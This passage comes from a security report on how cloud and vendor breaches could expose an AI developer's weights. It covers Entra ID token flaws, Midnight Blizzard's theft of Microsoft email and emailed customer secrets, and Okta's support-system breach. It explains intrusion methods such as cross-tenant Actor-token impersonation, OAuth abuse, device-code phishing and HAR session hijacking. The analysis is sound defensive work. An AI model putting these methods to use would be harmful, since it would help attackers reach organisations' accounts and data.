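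How much the lack of evidence counts depends on how complete the logs are. An application's owner could check for forged tokens only in the application's own records, which rarely include the token or the key that signed it. In its *Storm-0558 Update*, published after Microsoft's September explanation, Wiz pointed out that the group might have held the key since about May 2021. It asked whether Microsoft's logs went back far enough and were detailed enough to rule out forged tokens for other services. Computer Weekly noted that Microsoft's September findings did not address whether OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams had been at risk.

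Wiz based the two-year period on the crash-dump explanation, which Microsoft later corrected. Company mail also became vulnerable to this technique only when Microsoft changed its mail systems in 2022, whereas personal accounts would have been exposed from the day the group obtained the key.

Cancelling the key may not have ended the risk everywhere at once. Some applications keep their own copy of Microsoft's key list and would have accepted the stolen key until they refreshed that copy, which Microsoft advises doing at least once a day. An attacker who had already entered an application could also have created a new credential there that would have kept working after the cancellation. Wiz described this as a possibility and did not report a case.

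Neither Wiz nor the Board named Azure's file-storage service, where a developer might keep model weights, among the applications that would have accepted the key.

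## Flaws in Microsoft's identity service found in 2025 and 2026

Storm-0558 forged tokens with a stolen key, but a flaw in the identity service's software can have the same effect without a theft. In 2025 and 2026 Microsoft fixed one flaw that could have given an outsider control of almost any customer's tenant, and another that could have let an outsider run code inside Entra ID. Microsoft says it found no sign that anyone had exploited either. Attackers did exploit a flaw in a related monitoring service, but it exposed only basic details about customers' tenants.

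### A token accepted in the wrong tenant

In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a researcher at the firm Outsider Security, was preparing conference talks when he found that a user of one Entra ID tenant could enter another as anyone in it. Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, describes two causes. Microsoft's services used an undocumented kind of token among themselves, and an old interface did not check which tenant such a token came from. Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2025-55241. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known software flaw.)

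Microsoft uses these tokens because one of its services often has to act for a user in another. For example, an administrator may create a group in Exchange Online, which then has to record the group in Entra ID. The process works roughly like this:

1. Exchange requests an "Actor token" from an older Microsoft sign-in service. The token contains the tenant's identifier and a genuine Microsoft signature.
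2. Exchange writes a second token that names the administrator, and puts the Actor token inside it. The second token has no signature.
3. The receiving service treats the request as the administrator's, because the Actor token shows that the sender may act for other people.

Anyone holding an Actor token could therefore write another person's name in the unsigned part and act as that person. The token worked for 24 hours, and Microsoft could not cancel it early. Mollema thinks the design should never have existed, because it lacked almost every security control he would want.

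Some customers could obtain an Actor token for their own tenant because linking a company's mail servers to Exchange Online used to involve a credential for Exchange. That token should have worked only in the customer's own tenant. However, Azure AD Graph, the old interface that programs use to read and change a tenant's directory of users, groups and permissions, accepted a genuine Actor token without checking that it came from the tenant named in the unsigned part, so the token could also work in other tenants.

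Mollema found the flaw while testing altered tokens. He changed the tenant identifier in a token and expected the interface to reject it. Instead, he got an error that the user did not exist, which suggested that the interface had accepted the token and looked for the user in the other tenant. When he named a real user in that tenant, the interface returned the data he asked for.

The mistake resembles the one that gave Storm-0558 access to company mail, except that the missing check was on the token's tenant rather than the type of signing key.

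#### What an attacker could have reached

An attacker who impersonated a Global Administrator, the role with complete control of a tenant, could have created accounts, changed permissions and entered any service that uses Entra ID for sign-in, including Exchange Online and SharePoint. Global Administrators can also grant themselves rights over the company's Azure subscriptions.

This last power matters most to an AI developer that keeps weights in Azure. An intruder could have moved from the directory to the control plane and given an account the role needed to read stored files. No one has shown that this happened to an AI developer or anyone else.

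Customers could not have protected themselves by changing their settings. Conditional Access, Microsoft's system for sign-in rules such as requiring an approved device, did not apply to Actor tokens. An attacker needed identifiers for the target tenant and one of its users, but Mollema argues that neither would have been a serious obstacle.

An attacker could also have used the flaw to move from one organisation to the next. Companies often invite outsiders into their tenants as guests, and the guests' records would have helped an attacker impersonate them in their home tenants. Mollema, who tested the individual steps only in his own tenants, estimated that an attacker could have needed only minutes to gather enough information to compromise most of the world's tenants. Microsoft's own tenant would probably have been among the first exposed, because customers often invite its consultants.

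Customers in Microsoft's national clouds, which are separate deployments with their own signing keys, were probably safe from an attacker in the public cloud. Mollema could not test this because he had no access to a national cloud, but he thought it unlikely that a token from the public cloud would have worked there.

Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, called the flaw "the most impactful vulnerability you can find in an identity provider" (Maruccia, *Microsoft patches critical Entra ID flaws that endangered millions of tenants*).

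#### What the logs could show

Microsoft told Mollema that its internal records showed no abuse. Customers could do little to check this for themselves, because the system logged some actions and not others:

- **Requesting an Actor token** left no log. Even if it had, the log would have been in the attacker's tenant, not the victim's.
- **Reading the directory** left no trace either. Azure AD Graph did not log individual requests, apart from a very limited preview. An intruder could have copied users' details, permissions, security policies and recovery keys for encrypted laptops.
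- **Changing the directory** usually created an entry in the victim's audit log, but the entry seemed to show a genuine administrator at work.

The audit entries did contain one oddity, the impersonated administrator's account name alongside the display name of Exchange. With help from the researchers Fabian Bader and Olaf Hartong, Mollema turned this into a search that customers can run on their logs. If the search finds nothing, that is reasonable evidence that no intruder changed anything in the period the logs cover, but an intruder could still have read the directory. To find out whether one did, customers depend on Microsoft's records, which they cannot inspect.

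#### The fix

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft released a worldwide fix on 17 July. On 6 August it also stopped the kind of credentials Mollema had used from obtaining Actor tokens for Azure AD Graph. Microsoft issued the CVE on 4 September, and Mollema published his account on 17 September. The flaw's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rose from 9.0 to the maximum of 10, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft patch of widespread Entra ID authentication flaw disclosed*. The score reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do, not whether anyone has used it.

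Actor tokens still exist. According to Mollema, the fixes essentially restrict their use to Microsoft's internal services, and Microsoft does not disclose how many services still depend on them. Maruccia reports that Microsoft is rapidly retiring the old protocols behind the flaw.

### A flaw that Microsoft wrongly reported as exploited

Microsoft (2026) published an advisory on 20 August for CVE-2026-69836, a flaw that could have let someone without an account run their own code in Entra ID over a network. Microsoft gave it a severity score of 10.0 and listed the cause as "deserialization of untrusted data". Deserialization means rebuilding data that was converted into a compact form for sending or storage. If an attacker has prepared the data, rebuilding it can run the attacker's code.

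Code running inside an identity service could be more dangerous than a single forged token, depending on which machine runs it and what that machine can reach. Microsoft did not say whether the code could have reached signing keys or customers' directories. It scored the flaw as one that could cause damage beyond the faulty component, but that score does not establish that an attacker could have entered customers' tenants.

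The advisory originally listed the flaw as exploited. Help Net Security's *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)* repeated this and said that Microsoft had not disclosed who was behind the attacks, when they started, how many organisations they affected or what the attackers did inside the service. Microsoft's record shows that on 21 August it changed the entry to "No" and said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. The Circuit, a security industry magazine, dates the retraction to 22 August and reports that Microsoft said it had applied the label by mistake. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Microsoft did not immediately explain the change.

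The correction is the best evidence available, and the original entry in the advisory could plausibly have been a mistake. Microsoft credits one of its own engineers, Robert Fitzpatrick, with finding the flaw. That is consistent with Microsoft finding it before any attacker did, although he could also have found it while investigating an attack. Outsiders cannot determine which happened because Microsoft published no technical details that customers could use to search their logs for signs of an attack.

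Although the warning was soon corrected, it shows how little a customer can do in such a case. Until the correction, an AI developer using Entra ID had reason to believe that intruders had got into the service that checks its staff's identities, and it could not tell from the advisory whether they had reached its tenant. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers and told customers they did not need to do anything.

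The Circuit reports that Microsoft also dealt with four other cloud flaws of maximum severity that week. Two were in Azure Arc, which manages machines that customers run outside Azure, and one was in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service. All three could have let attackers without an account gain higher permissions remotely. The fourth could have let an attacker run code on a hosted version of the Cassandra database.

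### The Entra Connect Health breach

Entra Connect Health is a Microsoft cloud service that monitors the identity servers many organisations run on their own premises alongside Entra ID. On 23 July 2026 Microsoft introduced a flaw into the service's API, the interface through which programs request its data. The flaw let outsiders read information about other organisations' tenants.

According to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data*, Microsoft found the flaw on 9 November, fixed it on 19 November and finished its investigation the next day. The flaw therefore existed for almost four months, including the ten days Microsoft took to fix it. Microsoft had fixed Mollema's far more serious flaw within three days of his report. Microsoft's notice to customers about the Connect Health flaw, as Help Net Security and other outlets describe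 it, does not explain what went wrong in the software.

The intruders could read:

- email addresses of technical contacts and administrators
- the tenant's identifier, name, initial domain name, country and region
- the type of Entra licence, whether the tenant had joined Connect Health, and whether and when its directory had last synchronised with the company's own servers
- an expired certificate, once used to register monitoring software with an internal Microsoft service that closed in late 2024

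Microsoft says the flaw did not expose passwords, password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords), tokens, valid cryptographic keys, the layout of customers' own servers or information about Azure subscriptions. Microsoft also said the API returned the certificate even though it was unused, according to *Entra Connect Health flaw exploited to read tenant metadata* (Reyes, 2026).

The data on this list would help an attacker write a convincing phishing message, though it would not give them access to a tenant. An administrator who posted Microsoft's notice on Reddit gave the example of an email saying that the company's directory synchronisation had failed overnight and asking the recipient to sign in and review it. Such an email is more believable if the sender knows that the company uses synchronisation and who manages it. Microsoft therefore advised customers to warn their administrators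 and to require a phishing-resistant second factor for technical contacts with privileged roles.

News reports differ on whether the attackers could also have changed anything. Gerke's *Microsoft räumt Datenabfluss ein* says the flaw let attackers manipulate certain monitoring settings. Cybernews' *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* says attackers could view tenant information but not modify it. Both could be correct if Gerke means settings in the monitoring service and Cybernews means the tenant's own details. Microsoft's notice says its investigation found unauthorised "read-only access" and no unauthorised changes to configurations. Microsoft still advised customers to review their Connect Health settings and sign-in logs.

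Microsoft has not disclosed who the attackers were, when they began or how many tenants they reached. More than a dozen administrators said on Reddit that they received the notice, and some companies that manage other firms' systems received notices for several clients, according to Reyes. These reports show that the attackers reached multiple tenants, but they are a poor basis for estimating the total.

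OpenAI has disclosed that it uses Entra ID for its research systems, but this does not show that it used Connect Health, which is mainly useful to organisations that run their own identity servers. Microsoft has not named any affected customers.

Microsoft gave customers a script that displays the kind of information the API could have returned about their tenant, but it shows current values rather than what the attackers took. The administrator on Reddit also wrote that there was "no public advisory or CVE yet". Microsoft first disclosed this flaw, which attackers had used, in private notices to the affected customers, although it had issued CVEs for several flaws that it said nobody had used.

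### How common such flaws are

Besides CVE-2025-55241 and CVE-2026-69836, six more Entra ID flaws with severity scores above 9 were disclosed between October 2025 and September 2026 (see table). STAR Labs, a security research company, summarises four of them in *CVE-2025-59246* (2025), *CVE-2026-42901* (2026), *CVE-2026-62916* (2026) and *CVE-2026-83941* (2026). CIRCL's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), a record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, and heise's *Microsoft patches vulnerability with highest risk rating in Entra ID* cover the other two.

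| Disclosed | Flaw | Severity | Stated cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | CVE-2025-59246 | 9.8 | None given | STAR Labs |
| January 2026 | CVE-2026-24305 | 9.3 | The service did not properly check what a user could do | CIRCL |
| April 2026 | CVE-2026-35431 | 10.0 | An outsider could make Microsoft's servers send requests for them | heise |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-42901 | 10.0 | The service did not properly check where a request came from | STAR Labs |
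| September 2026 | CVE-2026-62916 | 9.1 | An outsider could get round the sign-in check by another route | STAR Labs |
| September 2026 | CVE-2026-83941 | 9.9 | A permission check was missing, so a user with an account could gain higher permissions | STAR Labs |

The records list none of these six as exploited. Microsoft itself made that judgement for most of them, and the August correction shows that its labels can be wrong, at least briefly. The descriptions are also too short to show whether an attacker in one tenant could have entered another. For the April flaw, heise notes that Microsoft did not explain what an attack would look like or exactly what an attacker could have faked. CVE-2025-55241 is unusual because an outside researcher, Mollema, found it and explained how it worked. Without that write-up, it might have looked much like the entries in the table.

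Flaws in other shared services can also let attackers cross from one tenant into another. In 2025 ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, warned of a flaw in Azure's API Connections, which link customers' automated processes to other software. The connections ran through a management system that customers shared. An attacker with permission to change a single connection could have taken over connections in other tenants and used them to reach databases, accounts with outside services such as Salesforce, and Azure Key Vault, where customers store passwords and encryption keys. Microsoft blocked the known method, but ADGM warned that attackers might find a way around the block.

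These flaws were all in Microsoft's products, so they can't show whether its cloud is safer or less safe than Amazon's or Google's. AWS and Google Cloud also run sign-in and management services shared by many customers, and a missing check there could in principle have similar effects. Counts of published flaws are a poor way to compare the three companies. Microsoft says it issues CVEs for cloud flaws it has already fixed in order to be more transparent, and a provider that fixed as many without announcing them would appear to have a better record. Researchers also find more flaws in the systems they study most, and Mollema specialises in Microsoft's.

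## Customer secrets in email stolen from Microsoft by Russian intelligence

On 12 January 2024 Microsoft's security team discovered that intruders had been reading the company's own email since late November. Microsoft identified them as Midnight Blizzard, the SVR group. It has reported no evidence that the group compromised the systems that serve customers. But the stolen emails included correspondence with customers, some of which contained passwords and keys that the group then tried to use.

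### From an old test account to executives' mail

Microsoft (2024) explained how the group got in when it published guidance for other organisations' security staff on 25 January. The group began with a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. It targeted a limited number of accounts with few attempts, so that the failures would not lock the accounts or raise an alarm. It also sent its traffic through home internet connections, whose addresses change often and also carry legitimate traffic. One password worked on an old account that had no second factor, in a tenant that Microsoft had used for testing.

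Control of a test account should have been worth little. However, the group found an old test application there that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets a program reach data with tokens, according to permissions that a user has set. The group took over the application and went on in three steps:

1. It created more OAuth applications of its own.
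2. It created a new user account and used it to approve these applications in Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role called "full_access_as_app", which allows a program to open mailboxes.

The group did not need to forge anything, because the mail system let in applications that had permission to enter. This fits Microsoft's (2024) statement on 19 January that the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products or services. The weakness was in how Microsoft had set up its own tenants. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it let an application in a neglected test tenant reach its main one. Attackers also like OAuth applications because they can keep using them after losing the account they first broke into.

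Microsoft found the intrusion in its logs of Exchange Web Services, an interface that programs use to read mail. Searching for suspicious internet addresses would have helped little because the group changed them so often. Microsoft said its current policies would require a second login factor for any such tenant created today, and promised to apply its current standards to its older systems even where this disrupted the business.

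Microsoft cut off the group's access to the mailboxes on or about 13 January, according to its filing with the US financial regulator, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). By then the group had had about six weeks to copy mail.

### What the group took and how it used it

Microsoft said that the group reached "a very small percentage" of its corporate email accounts and took some messages and attached documents. The accounts belonged to senior leaders and to staff in cybersecurity, legal and other departments. At first the group was looking for information about itself. According to a Reuters report carried by Rappler, the targets included researchers who had been investigating the group.

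Even a small percentage of accounts can hold mail from many customers, because lawyers and security staff deal with customers across the business. Microsoft has not said how many accounts the group read.

On 8 March Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using the stolen information to gain, or try to gain, further access. The group had got into some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems, and was also trying to use "secrets of different types it has found". Only some of these secrets came from correspondence with customers. The others were presumably Microsoft's own, which could explain how the group moved from email to source code, though Microsoft did not describe the steps.

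SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Says Russian Gov Hackers Stole Source Code* describes a theft, but Microsoft said only that the hackers had accessed code. The article notes that Microsoft did not say which code or internal systems they accessed. Customers and other outsiders therefore can't tell whether the group saw code for an identity or storage service, which would be more useful to an attacker than code for a game.

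Microsoft also said that the group had increased the volume of some parts of its attack, such as password sprays, by as much as ten times in February compared with an already large volume in January. That figure is a maximum and does not measure how many attempts succeeded. The group was therefore still attacking after it lost access to the mailboxes. Microsoft thought the group might be using the stolen mail to work out where to attack next. In its amended filing of the same day, it warned that further unauthorised access might occur.

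### How a customer's key ends up in a provider's mailbox

A Microsoft representative told CRN's *Microsoft* that the customers' secrets included passwords, credentials, certificates and keys. Microsoft did not explain why customers had put these in emails, but ordinary business offers plenty of occasions. During a sale, a customer might give the provider's staff a login to a trial system. During setup, the two sides may need to exchange a certificate so that their systems trust each other. If a program then fails to read a file, an engineer under pressure may send the provider an access key so that someone there can reproduce the fault. (Customers also leave secrets in files that they upload to support desks.)

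Once a customer emails a key to Microsoft, at least two organisations have copies of it. Microsoft's staff may forward the message to colleagues or attach it to a longer discussion, and the customer can't see this. The customer's rules about who may read the key don't control the copies in Microsoft's mail.

Some of these secrets, such as passwords and access keys, can keep working until someone changes them, whereas access tokens soon expire. Keys and certificates often work without a second factor.

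The customer could quickly cancel the secret if it knew of the theft, but it usually doesn't know. The engineer who sent the key may have forgotten it or left the company, and nothing has gone wrong in the customer's own systems. A customer can search its sent mail for keys that it gave to a provider, and cancelling those would be worthwhile even without a known breach. The search would miss keys that a contractor sent from another company's account, or that the provider's staff wrote in their own messages after a call. It also wouldn't show which of the provider's mailboxes the thieves had opened.

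#### A one-second login

The US Department of Veterans Affairs is the clearest public example. *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up* (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024) reports that the group found a single set of the department's credentials in the stolen mail. Around January 2024 it used them to enter a test environment in the department's Microsoft cloud account for one second. Terrence Hayes, the department's press secretary, told Military Times that the group's purpose was "presumably to see if the credentials worked" (Air Force Times, 2024).

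The credentials did work. The department used the environment to test new web applications before release, and it contained no veterans' data, according to GovTech. Microsoft told the department in March. The department then changed the exposed credentials and its other logins across its Microsoft environments. It read through the emails the group had seen and found no more credentials in them.

The group got into a customer's own part of the cloud by stealing email from the provider. It did so around January and the department heard in March, so the group may have had a working login for two months or more before anyone cancelled it. The damage was slight because the credentials gave access to little. If the same email had contained an access key to a storage account, the group could have read whatever the account held. Nobody has reported that this happened to an AI developer.

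### The order to US agencies

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can order civilian federal agencies to deal with urgent threats. It issued Emergency Directive 24-02 to them on 2 April 2024 and published it on 11 April. In *ED 24-02*, CISA describes the theft of agencies' correspondence with Microsoft as "a grave and unacceptable risk". It says the group was gaining or attempting to gain access to customers' systems with authentication details that customers and Microsoft had shared by email.

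The directive covered every agency whose correspondence Microsoft and CISA had identified as stolen. CISA gave them these tasks:

- **Known or suspected secrets.** An agency that learned of an exposed token, password, API key or other credential had to deal with it immediately. By 30 April it also had to reset credentials in the associated applications, switch off applications it no longer needed, and search its logs of sign-ins, issued tokens and other account activity for signs of misuse.
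- **All the other stolen mail.** Every affected agency had to identify the full content of its correspondence with the compromised Microsoft accounts and analyse the risk by 30 April. If it found more secrets, it had to tell CISA and treat them in the same way.
- **Reports.** Agencies had to report their progress by 8 April and again by 1 May, and then weekly where they still had credentials to replace.

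Even the government depended on Microsoft to find out what had been stolen. Microsoft agreed to give agencies metadata (details about a message, not its text) for the stolen emails that contained secrets. It would provide metadata for the rest of the stolen federal correspondence if a joint federal investigative task force asked. CISA said in its news release that the required actions were "predicated on notification of exposed credentials by Microsoft". CISA also made agencies read the correspondence themselves, probably because they could not rely on Microsoft's search for secrets alone.

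The directive did not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or private companies. In a public alert, CISA (2024) said that other organisations might have been affected and encouraged them to contact their Microsoft account team with questions. It advised everyone to use strong passwords and multi-factor authentication, and not to share unprotected sensitive information through insecure channels. An AI developer whose mail was in the stolen accounts would therefore have had no deadline for replacing its keys, and no government body would have checked whether it had done so.

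In January 2026 CISA closed ten emergency directives issued from 2019 to 2024 (Smith, 2026, *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*). ED 24-02 appears to be one of them. According to TechRadar's *10 emergency directives retired as CISA declares them redundant*, CISA said that agencies had carried out the directives or that a standing order now covered them. The standing order is about installing software updates, so it would not replace an instruction to find and cancel emailed secrets.

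### Notices that took months

By March, Microsoft had begun contacting customers as it found their secrets in the stolen mail. In late June it was still telling customers that the group had taken their emails, according to ITPro Today's *More Microsoft Customers Learn Russian Hackers Saw Their Emails* (2024). Some were hearing for the first time, and others were receiving more detail. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Alerts More Customers to Email Theft in Expanding Midnight Blizzard Hack* describes a secure portal where customers could view their stolen emails. Microsoft did not say how many customers it had told or how many emails the group had taken.

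The US Agency for Global Media, which supplies news to countries where governments restrict the press, said in July 2024 that Microsoft had notified it "a couple months ago". The agency said it had lost no sensitive security or personal data. The Peace Corps said the notice had allowed its staff to "mitigate the vulnerability" and declined to say more. The breach also exposed more than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities, according to earlier Bloomberg reporting that Gorrivan and colleagues cite. Of the customers in their article, only the Department of Veterans Affairs described the hackers signing in.

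Reading a large volume of stolen mail takes time, and Microsoft had reason to search first for messages containing secrets, since these posed the most immediate danger. Even so, Microsoft took more than five months after detecting the theft to warn some customers. The group tried at least one customer's credentials around January, before Microsoft had warned that customer.

No AI developer has publicly said that it received a notice, but this is only weak evidence that none did, because Microsoft declined to name the affected customers and Bloomberg put its questions to federal agencies, which are more likely than private companies to answer. OpenAI and Microsoft worked together closely throughout this period, so some of their correspondence may have been in the stolen mailboxes. It is not publicly known whether any was, or whether it contained keys.

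### What Microsoft said about AI systems

Microsoft's first statement was more reassuring than its second, and the differences affect what a developer can conclude from either.

| Subject | 19 January 2024 | 8 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | No evidence of access | The group had access to some repositories |
| Microsoft's other systems | No evidence of access to production systems | The group had access to some internal systems; no mention of production systems |
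| Customers | No evidence of access to "customer environments" | No evidence of a compromise of "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems" |
| AI systems | No evidence of access | No mention |

Microsoft corrected its statement about source code but neither repeated nor withdrew the one about AI systems. Its amended filing does not mention AI systems either. Microsoft does not appear to have revised the January statement about them since, so it remains the company's public position.

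That wording gives little assurance. Microsoft published it a week after discovering the intrusion and limited it to the evidence "to date". In March it said that it had seen the group reuse stolen information "in recent weeks", so the statement on source code may have been correct in January and out of date by March. The same could have happened with AI systems. But Microsoft was correcting the record in March, and access to AI systems would have mattered to its customers and shareholders, so its silence about them probably means that it had found nothing new. Microsoft also did not define "AI systems", which could mean its own AI products, the machines that run OpenAI's models for customers, or stored copies of OpenAI's technology.

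Microsoft's March statement about customers is narrower than it first seems. The Department of Veterans Affairs says that the group entered the department's cloud test environment around January, and that Microsoft told it so in March. The two statements can both be true if "customer-facing systems" means the services that Microsoft runs, and not the areas within them that customers control. On that reading, a thief could use a developer's emailed key to open its storage account and steal a file without contradicting Microsoft's assurance, because Azure itself would have worked correctly.

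### The group's later use of shared suppliers

In 2023 the group also breached Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sells servers and cloud services. The company learned of the breach on 12 December, a month before Microsoft discovered the theft of its mail, according to CRN.

Reports from 2025 and 2026 show that the group continued to steal access to Microsoft 365, but mainly by deceiving users. Its usual method has been device-code phishing, which exploits the sign-in process for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions. The attacker starts a sign-in and receives a short code, then persuades the victim to type that code into Microsoft's genuine page. When the victim completes the sign-in, the attacker's session gains access. According to Microsoft (2026), the group has used this method since August 2024.

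In 2026 a branch of the group combined this method with attacks on hotel Wi-Fi. From early May it redirected guests' traffic at hotels and other venues to its own servers, which offered fake software updates containing malware. From mid-July some guests instead saw instructions to enter a device code. Microsoft noticed that many of the affected networks used similar equipment and management systems, and suspected that the group might have gained access to services that several venues shared.

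Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) supports that suspicion. Anthropic could see part of the operation because the attackers used its Claude models to build and run their tools. It found that they had compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and had used stolen administrator credentials to change the settings that direct guests' traffic. They also stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports that link the attackers to Midnight Blizzard.

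The group also used another shared supplier, Plerdy, a Ukrainian service that website owners use to study their visitors. Between 27 August and 3 September 2026 it inserted its own code into Plerdy's tracking script, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits* (2026). The security company Sekoia, which found the operation, links it to the group with "moderate to high confidence". Thousands of websites load the script. Infosecurity Magazine's *APT29 Watering Holes Target Unpatched iPhones and Android Devices* reports that the compromise exposed hundreds of them, and that the code stole browser cookies from phones without recent updates. A stolen cookie can let a thief into an account, such as webmail, that the victim has already signed in to.

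None of these reports describes a new SVR intrusion at Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Hotel Wi-Fi firms and Plerdy hold far less of an AI developer's data than a cloud provider does, although a developer's employee could use a hotel network on a work trip.

Stolen email can also help an attacker even when it contains no secrets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Espionage Actor Star Blizzard Focuses on Cloud Identities* describes how a different Russian group broke into a US organisation's cloud documents in late 2025 and kept its access for months. The group then posed as one of the organisation's employees to contact someone at a second organisation, and obtained that person's password and Entra ID tokens. A cloud provider's email would offer similar material for approaching its customers, including the names of people who work together and the problems they are trying to solve.

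Midnight Blizzard may also have become more interested in AI developers. In its report on the hotel attacks, Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation. When Midnight Blizzard broke into Microsoft's email in 2023, it first looked for what Microsoft knew about the group. It would have the same reason to read the email of security staff at a developer that was investigating it.

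## Customer secrets in vendors' support systems and connected apps

Microsoft's customers had sent it secrets by email. Other suppliers collect customers' secrets through help desks and through apps that connect to customers' data. The best-documented cases are the 2023 breach of the support system at Okta, which sells sign-in services to companies, and the 2025 theft of tokens from Drift, a website chatbot owned by the sales-software company Salesloft.

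### How a help desk comes to hold live credentials

Suppose an administrator at an AI developer can't load a page in the company's sign-in system and asks the vendor for help. The support agent asks for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, a recording of the browser's exchanges with a website, to reproduce the fault. Okta's support staff routinely ask for these files, according to *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* by its chief security officer, David Bradbury (2023).

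The recording can also contain the administrator's session token. A website gives the browser this token after sign-in, often in a cookie, and the browser sends it with each later request to prove that the user has signed in. Like an access token, it works for anyone who copies it. A second factor usually doesn't help, because the administrator has already passed the second-factor check.

People who report faults in a sign-in system are often its administrators, so the tokens in these files can grant unusually broad access. Customers also paste keys and logs into the text of support requests.

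### The breach of Okta's support system

Okta's support system is separate from the service that signs in its customers' staff. The intruder reached only the support system, but the files there were enough to enter some customers' Okta tenants.

*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) traces the breach to a service account, an account for software rather than a person, that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password had ended up in that profile's Google account. Okta thinks the intruder most likely got them by compromising that Google account or one of the employee's own devices.

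The intruder had access from 28 September to 17 October 2023 and opened files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total. Some were HAR files, and the intruder used tokens from these to take over sessions at five customers. Three of the five, 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare, published their own accounts of the attack.

1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. Microsoft's investigators had made a similar assumption about their customers a few months earlier, in the Storm-0558 case. When Okta examined its own logs, it looked for people opening files through support cases. The intruder had gone straight to the system's Files tab, which produced a different type of log entry, so Okta missed the downloads for 14 days. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta an internet address that the attacker had used. Okta used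 it to find the service account on 16 October and disabled the account the next day.

Okta then cancelled the session tokens in the files it knew the intruder had taken, but its logs lacked the last hours of the intrusion. On 19 October it found more downloads, cancelled the tokens in those too, and identified Cloudflare as the fifth target. An intruder had entered Cloudflare's Okta tenant on 18 October, after Okta had disabled the service account, so Cloudflare's token was probably in one of the files Okta had missed.

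#### The list of support users

Okta's estimate of the damage grew with each announcement. It first said that a "very small number" of customers were affected, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2023). On 3 November it put the number at 134, and at the end of that month it announced that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system.

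Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* explains how the company had missed this. The intruder ran a report on the support system's users on 28 September. When Okta's staff recreated the report, their file was smaller than the download recorded in the logs. They later realised that the intruder had removed the report's filters, so the download had covered every user of the system. For 99.6% of the users, the only contact details in the report were a name and an email address. The report covered customers of both Okta's main products, except those in two US government environments with a separate support system.

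The list contained no credentials, but it would help an attacker phish administrators. Many support users administer their own company's Okta tenant and sign in to both with the same account. Okta said 94% of its customers required a second factor for administrators, so a stolen password would have been most dangerous at the remaining 6%. An AI developer that used Okta's main products at the time was probably on the list, even if it had never uploaded a file.

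### How three customers noticed

On 29 September, a member of the IT team at 1Password, which makes a password manager, received an unexpected email suggesting that they had requested a report listing the company's Okta administrators. TechTarget (2023) quotes the company as saying that the employee recognised this was wrong. The intruder was using the session in which the employee had created a HAR file for Okta, according to Security Affairs. 1Password's chief technology officer, Pedro Canahuati (2023), wrote in *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* that the company ended the activity immediately and found no compromise of users' data. The company did not confirm the cause until 20 October.

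The most detailed account comes from BeyondTrust (2023), which sells tools for controlling administrators' access. On 2 October one of its administrators uploaded a HAR file at Okta's request. Within 30 minutes someone used the session cookie from that file at an IP address in Malaysia. The intruder could not open the Okta administration console, because a BeyondTrust rule let only company-managed devices running Okta's verification app do so. The intruder then sent commands through Okta's API, which the rule did not cover, and created an account named "svc_network_backup" to resemble BeyondTrust's service accounts.

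BeyondTrust's monitoring raised several alerts, and its staff disabled the new account before the intruder could use it. The administrator's phishing-resistant second factor had not stopped the intruder from using the stolen session, but it let the investigators rule out phishing and look for another source. By the next day they had ruled out their own systems and suspected Okta's support organisation. BeyondTrust asked Okta to escalate the case on 3 October and explained its suspicions in calls on 11 and 13 October. Okta confirmed the breach on 19 October.

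Cloudflare, an internet network and security company, detected an intruder on 18 October, more than 24 hours before Okta notified it. According to Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, the intruder took a session token from a support ticket that a Cloudflare employee had created, and compromised two employee accounts in the company's Okta tenant.

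All three companies noticed the attack in their own systems rather than first hearing of it from Okta. But they sell security products and have staff who know what to look for, so their experience is weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary customer would notice.

### The credentials that Cloudflare forgot

Cloudflare believed it had contained the October attack before the intruder could gain lasting access, but in November an intruder came back with credentials stolen in October. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas write in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare meant to replace every credential leaked through the Okta compromise, but left four of the thousands unchanged. It mistakenly thought that nobody used these four, which were one service token and three service accounts. Their account does not explain how a stolen support session exposed so many credentials, but the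 intruder had entered Cloudflare's Okta tenant with administrator rights, which may have given access to them.

Each of the four opened something:

- a token for Moveworks, an outside service, gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which held its internal wiki and bug database
- an account for Smartsheet, another outside service, had administrator rights over the bug database
- an account for Bitbucket opened Cloudflare's source code
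- an account for an AWS environment gave access to a small app marketplace, which Cloudflare had cut off from its main network and customers' data

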